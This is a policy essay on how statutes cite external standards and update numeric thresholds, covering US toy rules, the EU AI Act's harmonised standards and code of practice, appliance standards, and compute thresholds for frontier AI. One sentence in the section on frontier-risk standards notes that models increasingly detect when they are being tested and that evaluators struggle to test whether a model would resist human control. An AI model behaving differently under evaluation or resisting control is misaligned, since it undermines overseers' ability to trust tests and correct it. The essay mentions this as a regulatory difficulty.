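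If an agency does nothing under an ordinary delegation, the old number stays in place, whereas under the toy law the new one takes effect. The commission still publishes a rule to correct the citation in its regulations, but the statute sets the deadline. This addresses the main weakness of the agencies that left chemical limits unchanged for decades, which was that nobody forced them to start revising them.

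The toy law is also easier to defend in court than Pennsylvania's because the commission can reject a revision. Congress also told the commission to write its own rules, stricter than ASTM's, if they would further reduce the risk of injury.

The design has limits. The commission has only 90 days to answer a narrow question, so a revision that improves safety slightly will pass even if it leaves a serious hazard in place. The law also can't make ASTM revise anything, and slightly more than six years passed between the 2017 and 2023 editions. That gap may not matter much for toy chests, but if the compute needed for a given AI capability fell sixfold each year, a threshold left unchanged for six years would be about 47,000 times too high.

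### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies usually hold the copyright in their standards and sell copies to pay for their work. Once a law makes a standard compulsory, people may have to buy a copy to find out what the law requires.

The nonprofit Public.Resource.Org buys such standards and posts them online for free. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued it in 2013. Nine years later, a district court held that it could post 184 of the disputed standards in full because the law had incorporated them, but could not post 32 others that the law had not incorporated.

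In *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington held that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes was fair use, an exception to copyright. The standards bodies argued that free copies would ruin their sales, but after years of copying they had little evidence of lost income. The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law, so a company that sells copies could still be liable, as could anyone who posts a new edition before the law adopts it.

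The European Court of Justice reached a similar result on different grounds. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, had asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that the public's interest in knowing the law overrode the reasons for secrecy.

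The ruling concerned the EU's rules on access to documents, so it did not abolish copyright in standards or require the Commission to publish all of them. But it threatened the standards bodies' income just as they were drafting standards for AI. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act implementation risks* (2024) listed the ruling among the risks to the AI Act's reliance on standards. The first standard for the Act is still sold as a PDF.

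### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, an article in Internet Policy Review, points out that the AI Act, unlike earlier EU digital laws, follows the model of the EU's product safety laws. Under that model, legislators write general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust and to allow human oversight, but it doesn't specify an error rate.

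The Commission asks two private bodies to write the standards, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical products, CENELEC. Their joint AI committee drafts a text, the public and national standards bodies comment on it, and the national bodies normally vote on it. The Commission then assesses the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

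Citation gives the standard its legal effect. Under Article 40 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), the law presumes that a system meeting a cited standard also meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the burden of proof then shifts to the authorities. For example, if a company's software for ranking job applicants follows a cited standard on accuracy, a regulator who thinks the software is too inaccurate has to prove that it doesn't comply. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show by other means that its software is accurate enough.

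For some products, applying a standard can also save manufacturers the cost of an outside assessor. Certain EU safety laws let them assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the EU's 2026 amendment, they can do this for a product containing high-risk AI only if they have also applied standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Manufacturers can't meet that condition while most of the standards are missing.

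These references are static, meaning the Commission cites a dated edition of a standard. A revised edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and cited it too. This keeps a public body in control but adds a step to every update.

### Why the standards were late

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Commission updated the request in June 2025. The new deadline was August 2025 according to the European Parliament and August 2026 according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. Most of the standards were late under either deadline.

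Smith, in a newsletter on AI standards, blames the complexity of the work, a timetable that was tight from the start, and the standards bodies' limited resources. Smith also points to the committee, which was one of the largest and most diverse in European standard-setting and needed broad agreement. It couldn't simply adopt international standards either, because the Act has requirements that no international project covered. The last problem is probably the hardest to avoid, since a legislature that asks for something new can't expect to find a finished standard for it.

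In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already on the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote, and any comments on it would wait for the next edition. CEN and CENELEC called these measures exceptional and stressed that the public consultation would stay open to everyone. But the measures saved time by cutting back on the consensus that is supposed to justify using such standards.

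The first standard, EN 18286, sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the procedures an organisation uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it. That was about three years and five months after the original request. The other standards were still in development in October. One of them covers risk management, and the committee had released a draft for consultation in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

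If a standard is late or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, and following them earns the same presumption. But under a recital reproduced on Springlex, an unofficial copy of the Act, the Commission should consider whether technical complexity caused the delay before it steps in. That discourages the Commission from using this fallback when companies are most likely to need it. The European Union amendment lists both the common specifications and the standards they were supposed to replace as late.

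### New dates for the high-risk duties

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, education and border control, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. By late 2025 it was clear that companies would have few or no standards to follow by August 2026.

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have tied the start of the duties to the readiness of standards, common specifications or official guidelines. Once the Commission decided that enough of these were available, the duties would have begun six months later for the listed uses and 12 months later for products. Without such a decision, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

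The European Parliament and the Council kept those two final dates and dropped the mechanism. Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons. The full Parliament backed fixed dates by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council had taken the same position two weeks earlier, and Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a shared concern that nobody would know when the rules would start.

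A European Union briefing from March 2026 shows that businesses disagreed about whether the start date of the duties should depend on when standards were ready. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted to keep this link because its members need standards and guidance before they can comply. Telecommunications companies wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for the fixed dates that legislators eventually chose.

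The choice mattered less than argued, because the fixed dates are the latest the Commission had proposed. If the Commission had decided on 1 January 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties for the listed uses would have begun on 1 July, five months earlier than they will now. If the standards had never been ready, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 under either version. Legislators therefore gave up the chance of an earlier start, and small firms lost little protection against missing standards.

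They also kept control of the timetable. Under the Commission's version, the date the law began to apply would have depended partly on how quickly a private committee worked, and companies could have had as little as six months' warning.

Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the amendment more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels only bought itself time. This criticism is largely fair on standards. The amendment tells the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together, but it does little to speed up the existing work. If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027, legislators will have to choose between enforcing the duties without them and postponing the duties again.

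### The code of practice as a quicker substitute

Article 40 also covers general-purpose models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for them. It relies on the code of practice instead. Independent experts began drafting the code in autumn 2024, with comments from around a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Producing the code took less than a quarter of the time between the Commission's request for other standards and the citation of the first one.

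The experts could work quickly because they did not need consensus. They took comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups, but the chairs decided what went in. They could also address the dangers of the most advanced models directly. The safety chapter requires companies to assess the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

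Following the code gives a company less legal benefit than following a harmonised standard would. A provider may use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the European Union amendment confirms that following it does not create a presumption of conformity. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

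Until July 2026 the Commission could have made the code valid throughout the EU by a formal legal act. The amendment removed that power on the grounds that the code's limited legal effect made formal approval unnecessary. The Commission now assesses whether the code covers the Act's obligations and publishes its conclusion.

Even the EU GPAI Code of Practice, which was written for this purpose, leaves a lot open. One of its measures requires providers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report published 15 months after the code, mainly interprets that measure and offers companies a checklist.

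### What American states have cited

SB 53 refers to outside standards in the loosest way. It requires a large frontier developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice into its safety framework. The law doesn't name a standard or an edition, and following one earns no legal benefit. But the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer that commits to a particular standard in its framework may make that standard binding on itself.

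Colorado and Texas both cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a companion document on generative AI in July 2024. Both are voluntary guides that suggest how an organisation can identify, measure and manage risks, but neither sets a threshold for passing.

Colorado's 2024 act required companies that used high-risk AI to have a reasonable risk management programme. Programmes were to be judged partly against the latest version of the NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or a comparable framework. A company that met this and the act's other duties was presumed to have taken reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company that followed one of the frameworks also had a defence if it discovered and fixed a violation itself. Legislators replaced the act before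 it took effect, so nobody tested these provisions in court.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to hurt themselves. A company can avoid liability for a violation it finds through an internal review if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI document or another recognised framework.

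| Law and document | Edition | What following it earns |
|---|---|---|
| US toy law: ASTM F963 | Latest, unless the regulator rejects it | Nothing extra, because it is compulsory |
| AI Act: harmonised standards | The dated edition that the Commission has cited | A presumption of compliance |
| AI Act: code of practice | The code that the Commission has assessed | A way to demonstrate compliance, but no presumption |
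| SB 53: national and international standards | None named | No legal benefit |
| Colorado's 2024 act: NIST framework | Latest | Help towards a presumption of reasonable care, and a defence for violations found and fixed |
| Texas: NIST generative AI document | Latest | A defence for violations found by internal review |

The Colorado and Texas references are dynamic, and neither law requires a state official to approve a new version before it counts. This exposes the states to changes in federal policy. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework. Colorado's act was about discrimination, so an administration that opposed the law could have rewritten a document its legislators relied on. The act let the state's attorney general designate other frameworks, but not remove the NIST one.

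The damage would have been limited, because the framework only helped companies defend themselves. For the same reason, these references do little to keep the law's requirements up to date. If NIST published a much stricter version, Texas companies could ignore it and lose only a possible defence.

### Who writes the standards

Companies that build a technology usually know the most about it, and a standards committee gives a regulator access to their engineers at little public cost. The committee also gives those companies a large say in the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the European AI committee came from companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the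 work was.

A membership count doesn't prove that the standards favour industry. The toy committee includes many manufacturers too, and its standard has grown stricter over time. CEN and CENELEC set up a task group to bring in under-represented groups, and EU rules guarantee a role for organisations that speak for consumers, workers and small firms. Taking part is still hard for these groups because drafting takes years of meetings. A large company can pay several employees to attend, while a civil rights group might have to choose one working group to follow.

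Public oversight can offset some of this influence if the overseer can judge the work. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has decades of injury data it can use to assess a change in a toy test. The European Commission has no comparable record for AI, and because it needs finished standards, it has a reason to accept weak ones.

### Standards for frontier risks

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 concern how an organisation manages its AI systems. A developer could satisfy either by assigning responsibilities, keeping records and reviewing its procedures, and still release a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. Neither standard specifies how to test for that ability or sets a limit on it.

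Consensus standards usually record methods that specialists already agree on, and few such methods exist for the most serious AI risks. Evaluators disagree about how to test whether a model would resist human control, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A committee could standardise a test anyway, but the test might be obsolete before the standard is published.

Standards could be more useful for narrower questions that specialists can agree on. For example, a committee could specify how to count training compute when a run crashes and restarts, or what records a developer must keep so that an auditor can check the total. Regulators need that kind of detail, and a legislature has little reason to write it.

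The threshold that determines which models a law covers is a poor candidate for an outside standard. If a statute defined a frontier model by the latest edition of an international standard, the definition might keep up with the technology, but the companies with the most engineers on the standards committee would help decide whether the law applied to them.

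## What designs combine a fixed number with a power to change it?

A statute can set a number and also specify how it will change. Congress has let agencies replace its figures, barred them from weakening the replacements, scheduled reductions years in advance and attached penalties to agency delay. The most reliable of these clauses changed the number, or triggered an unwelcome consequence, if nobody acted. When a clause depended on an agency to start a review, the review was often late.

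### Appliance standards that can only get tighter

In the US appliance-efficiency programme, Congress wrote limits into statute and let the Department of Energy replace them. The department had decided in the early 1980s that most appliances needed no standard, but a court rejected that decision in 1985. Two years later Congress set the first limits itself. According to the U.S. Code's *Energy conservation standards*, a manual-defrost refrigerator made from 1990 could use 16.3 kilowatt-hours a year for each cubic foot of adjusted volume, plus 316. A model with an adjusted volume of 20 cubic feet could use 642 kilowatt-hours a year. By 2001 the department's own formula allowed the same model about 425 kilowatt-hours.

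The Department of Energy may tighten an appliance standard but may not adopt one that lets the appliance use more energy. The main dispute over this ban concerned air conditioners. The Clinton administration tightened their standard by 30 percent in January 2001, and the Bush administration then cut the increase to 20 percent. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that the Bush administration had acted too late, because the ban applied as soon as the department published the stricter standard.

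Since 2007 the department has also had to review each standard every six years and either propose a new one or explain why the existing one is adequate. It has often missed this deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) reports that 16 standards were overdue for review in March 2019 and that states and nonprofits have sued over such delays.

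In May 2025 the department announced 24 actions to change its efficiency standards, and by August 2026 two had taken effect and ended regulation of the products concerned. The department argues, among other things, that the ban on weaker standards protects only the levels Congress originally wrote, so the 642-kilowatt-hour refrigerator could return. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) argues that this misreads the text, which forbids "any amended standard" that raises energy use. Legal Planet's reading is the more natural one, since a ban that protected only the original numbers would have little effect after two or three updates.

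A one-way clause binds the agency but not Congress, which in 2025 used the Congressional Review Act to cancel three of the department's stricter standards.

### Why a one-way power suits refrigerators better than AI models

The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise that threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The same limit would apply to the bill's revenue and spending thresholds for large developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

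The best argument for letting officials raise a threshold but not lower it is that training budgets keep growing, so more models cross a fixed threshold each year. Small companies would also know that officials could not extend the law to them by lowering the threshold.

But the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. The bill tells the Under Secretary to aim for a threshold that covers the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Suppose officials found that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help a novice build a weapon. At the next two-yearly review, they would have to decide whether an increase was warranted, publish their decision that it was not, and leave the model uncovered. The states might not be able to fill the gap either, because the bill would stop them from passing new laws on developers' transparency,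 audits and incident reports, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong.

A raise-only power also favours the developers who need the least compute. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a threshold of 10^25 would probably affect it more than most of them (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He still thought the lower threshold was reasonable.

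A power that could only lower the number would have the opposite fault, since it could not exempt ordinary models as training budgets grew. Energy limits for refrigerators avoid this problem because a lower limit is always stricter, applies to the same manufacturers as before, and becomes easier to meet as technology improves. Lowering a compute threshold, however, brings in new companies, and changes in technology can justify moving the threshold in either direction.

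Legislators who worry more about covering too few models than too many, or the reverse, could let an agency move the threshold either way but make one direction harder. For example, the agency could lower the threshold by ordinary rulemaking but raise it only after publishing evidence that the models that would no longer be covered are safe.

### Penalties for inaction

In 1984 Congress wanted companies to stop burying untreated hazardous waste but doubted that the EPA would write the rules in time. The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments therefore banned land disposal of these wastes unless the EPA set treatment standards for them by certain dates.

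The deadlines for solvents and dioxins came first, in November 1986. The EPA then had to deal with most of the remaining wastes in three batches, due in August 1988, June 1989 and May 1990. If it missed the deadline for either of the first two batches, companies could still bury the waste in better-built landfills, provided they certified that no practical treatment was available. If it missed the last deadline, the ban became complete. People in the field called the first penalty the "soft hammer" and the second the "hard hammer".

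The EPA met the first deadline, let the soft hammer apply to some wastes in the early batches, and issued the final set of standards on 8 May 1990, the day the hard hammer was due to take effect. That is a much better record than the agency's 31 years without adding to its list of air pollutants. Manufacturers usually gain from a late rule, but here they would have had nowhere to put their waste, which is probably why the agency did better. Speed did not guarantee good rules, and in 1992 a federal appeals court threw out parts of the last set because they let companies dilute some wastes when the statute required treatment.

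An AI law could cut the compute threshold by 90 percent whenever the agency misses a yearly review. Companies just below the threshold would then press the agency to finish its review. A default that raised the threshold would work less well, because the people it exposed to risk would be scattered and might not notice. Either default works only if people believe it will take effect, and companies may find it easier to lobby the legislature for a postponement than to press the agency, as happened with the AI Act's high-risk duties.

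### Schedules and formulas

The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate, to a falling percentage of past production and consumption. The Act itself sets the limit at 90 percent at first, 60 percent from 2024, 30 from 2029, 20 from 2034 and 15 from 2036. The EPA divides each year's allowance among companies. It may speed up the schedule if someone petitions it to, but may not slow it down.

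The 2024 cut took effect on time. In 2025 the EPA proposed to relax some of its own deadlines for equipment that uses the gases, but it could not relax the caps. Congress had unusually good information when it set the caps, because substitutes already existed, manufacturers supported the law and an international treaty had set a similar schedule.

Nobody has comparable information about AI. A statute could cut a threshold of 10^26 sixfold every year to match Ho and colleagues' estimate of efficiency gains. After four years, the threshold would be 16 times too low if the true gain were threefold a year, and about 50 times too high if it were sixteenfold.

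A statute can include a formula that adjusts a number as conditions change, so legislators don't have to predict those changes. In 1976 Congress required companies to notify the antitrust agencies before mergers worth more than $15 million. The threshold stayed the same while the economy grew, and by fiscal year 2000 the agencies were receiving nearly 5,000 notices a year. Congress raised the threshold to $50 million, with annual adjustments for changes in gross national product starting in 2005. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. The Federal Trade Commission publishes the new figure every year and doesn't have to decide whether an update is needed.

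Tying a number to national product works because the government already measures it. A compute threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run, for example, would depend on a figure that developers keep secret for competitive reasons. Van Arsdale and Frazier compare a relative definition of frontier AI to generic drug approval, in which regulators judge a new product by its similarity to an approved one. A generic manufacturer can buy the original and analyse it, but an AI developer would need a competitor's confidential number. The law would have to make companies report their training runs to a regulator, which could then announce the threshold for the coming year.

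A relative threshold also has to use the right measure. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, guesses that the largest training runs of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. On that guess, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 1.3 × 10^26 operations and would have missed most of the year's Claude models, as California's fixed threshold did.

Companies have begun to publish one alternative measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan responded by releasing Anthropic's figures but identified three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a formula based on it alone would leave out one of the main sources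 of recent progress.

### Votes in Congress and expiry dates

Some bills let an agency draft the new number but leave the decision to Congress. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition by rule, but it has no effect until a joint resolution approving it becomes law. This avoids the constitutional problem in *INS v. Chadha*, because a joint resolution must pass both houses and be presented to the president.

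The proposal also makes an update at least as hard as passing a bill, because the department has to write a rule first and the resolution has no deadline for a vote and no protection from a filibuster. An earlier bill, the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have required only that the Secretary of Commerce send Congress any recommended changes at least every two years, much as California's technology department must do every year under SB 53. That bill died when its Congress ended.

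An approval clause works better with a guaranteed vote. The Trade Act of 1974 guaranteed presidents a vote on trade agreements within a fixed period, with no amendments and no filibuster, and Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993. The guarantee is limited because each house can change its own rules. In 2008 the House suspended the timetable for an agreement with Colombia, which Congress did not approve until 2011.

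The testing programme in the Hawley-Blumenthal proposal would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would force legislators to revisit the definition. The danger is that Congress could let the programme lapse even if almost all its members supported it. This happened to a federal programme that required plants holding more than set amounts of about 300 dangerous chemicals to guard against terrorist attacks. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme lapsed within days.

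Expiry dates can help officials who want fewer rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14270 directs agencies to add conditional expiry dates to certain regulations. The Energy Department cited the order when it announced its 2025 rollbacks. A legislature that wants to revisit a number without reopening the whole law could make only the number expire and specify the figure that replaces it.

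### Safeguards for an agency's power

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the experts' report that preceded SB 53, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They warn that legislators will probably leave it out unless someone champions it. They give SB 1047 as an example, although its final text did require yearly updates to the compute figures. They identify three worries that hinder updating: sudden changes could upset companies' plans, an agency could stretch the law beyond its purpose, and state agencies may lack the skill needed.

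They propose several safeguards:

- a purpose clause that limits what updates may cover
- a list of the data, criteria and public input the agency must consider
- reviews on predictable dates, with set procedures and proper notice
- a named official or body with access to experts and enough staff to make urgent changes between reviews

Their sample purpose clause would allow updates only to cover models that "represent the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. Because either condition is enough, an agency could lower the threshold to catch a cheap but dangerous model and still cover the most advanced ones. Neither SB 1047's purpose nor SB 53's would clearly have allowed both on its own.

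Arnold and Bernardo also recommend ways to free harmless models from the rules without changing the threshold. A law could exempt small businesses, put lighter duties on some developers, or excuse a model that had been in use for months without contributing to the risk. These exceptions would reduce the harm done by a threshold that is too low.

Fixed review dates can produce revisions that hardly matter. The Congressional Research Service examined 26 appliance rulemakings from 2013 to 2017 and found that 14 would have failed a minimum-savings test that the Energy Department adopted in 2020. Together, those 14 accounted for only 8 percent of the energy saved. For compute thresholds, missed reviews are a bigger concern than unimportant ones, because a year's delay can leave a threshold off by a factor of six.

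The text of the FRONTIER Act includes most of the safeguards. It states the aim of the thresholds, lists criteria, requires a review every two years, gives companies 180 days' notice and names an official, the Under Secretary. But it creates that position in a single line among its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Act authorises no funding or special hiring, whereas an earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write several sets of regulations, so reviewing the thresholds would probably be a low priority.

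### Four clauses in three futures

Suppose an AI law takes effect in January 2027, when the largest training run so far has used 10^27 operations. Its drafters are choosing among four clauses, all of which start with a threshold of 10^26:

- the statute fixes 10^26
- an agency may set any number
- an agency may set a number from 10^25 to 10^27
- the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run so far

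Over the next two years the largest training run grows 20-fold, in line with the past trend, and the legislature passes no amendments. By January 2029, a large model has set a new record of 2 × 10^28 operations, and a medium one has used 3 × 10^26. A small one can do whatever a 10^26 model could do in January 2027, a level of capability the legislators had considered dangerous.

In the first future, efficiency improves 16-fold a year, so the small model needs 3.9 × 10^23 operations. The agency updates the threshold every year and tries to cover all three models. In the other two futures, efficiency improves sixfold a year and the small model needs 2.8 × 10^24 operations. In one, a hostile administration sets the threshold as high as it can, and in the other, an inactive agency leaves it unchanged.

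| Clause | Rapid efficiency gains | Hostile administration | Inactive agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^26 | Large and medium | Large and medium | Large and medium |
| Agency-set | All three, at 3 × 10^23 | None, at 10^30 | Large and medium, at 10^26 |
| Agency-set, 10^25 to 10^27 | Large and medium, at 10^25 | Large only, at 10^27 | Large and medium, at 10^26 |
| A tenth of the largest run | Large only, at 2 × 10^27 | Large only, at 2 × 10^27 | Large only, at 2 × 10^27 |

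Which of these results is good depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced developers, the relative clause does well in every future. If it is meant to cover dangerous abilities, the relative clause is the worst of the four designs apart from an unlimited power in hostile hands, because it stops covering the medium model. At a sixfold gain, that model would be as capable as one trained with about 10^28 operations in January 2027, ten times the record at that time.

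Only the unlimited power ever allows a threshold low enough to cover the small model. That threshold, 3 × 10^23, is close to the 10^23 that the European Commission uses to help identify general-purpose models of any kind, so the law would cover a great many ordinary models and would need the exemptions that Arnold and Bernardo describe.

The limited power fails to reach the small model because the bottom of its range is too high, but this depends on the rate of progress. At a threefold yearly gain, the small model would need 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and a threshold of 10^25 would just catch it. Drafters who worry about faster gains could lower the bottom of the range to 10^23. They could also lower the top to the starting number, 10^26, so that a hostile administration could not raise the threshold, but then no later agency could raise it to exempt ordinary models.

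The first column also assumes that the agency can finish a rule every year. If each rule took four years, as GAO's 16 important rules did on average, the threshold would still be 10^26 in 2029 under both kinds of agency power, the same as with a fixed number. A penalty for inaction that cut the threshold to a tenth after each missed yearly review, with no lower limit, would bring it to 10^24 by January 2029, low enough to cover the small model in the inactive agency's column.

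The result for the hostile administration with unlimited power to change the threshold assumes that no court intervenes. A purpose clause would give judges a reason to reject a threshold of 10^30, but someone with standing would have to sue. The clause that ties the threshold to the largest training run assumes that someone keeps reporting that run. If officials stopped collecting the figures in 2027, the threshold would stay at 10^26 and the law would still cover the medium model.
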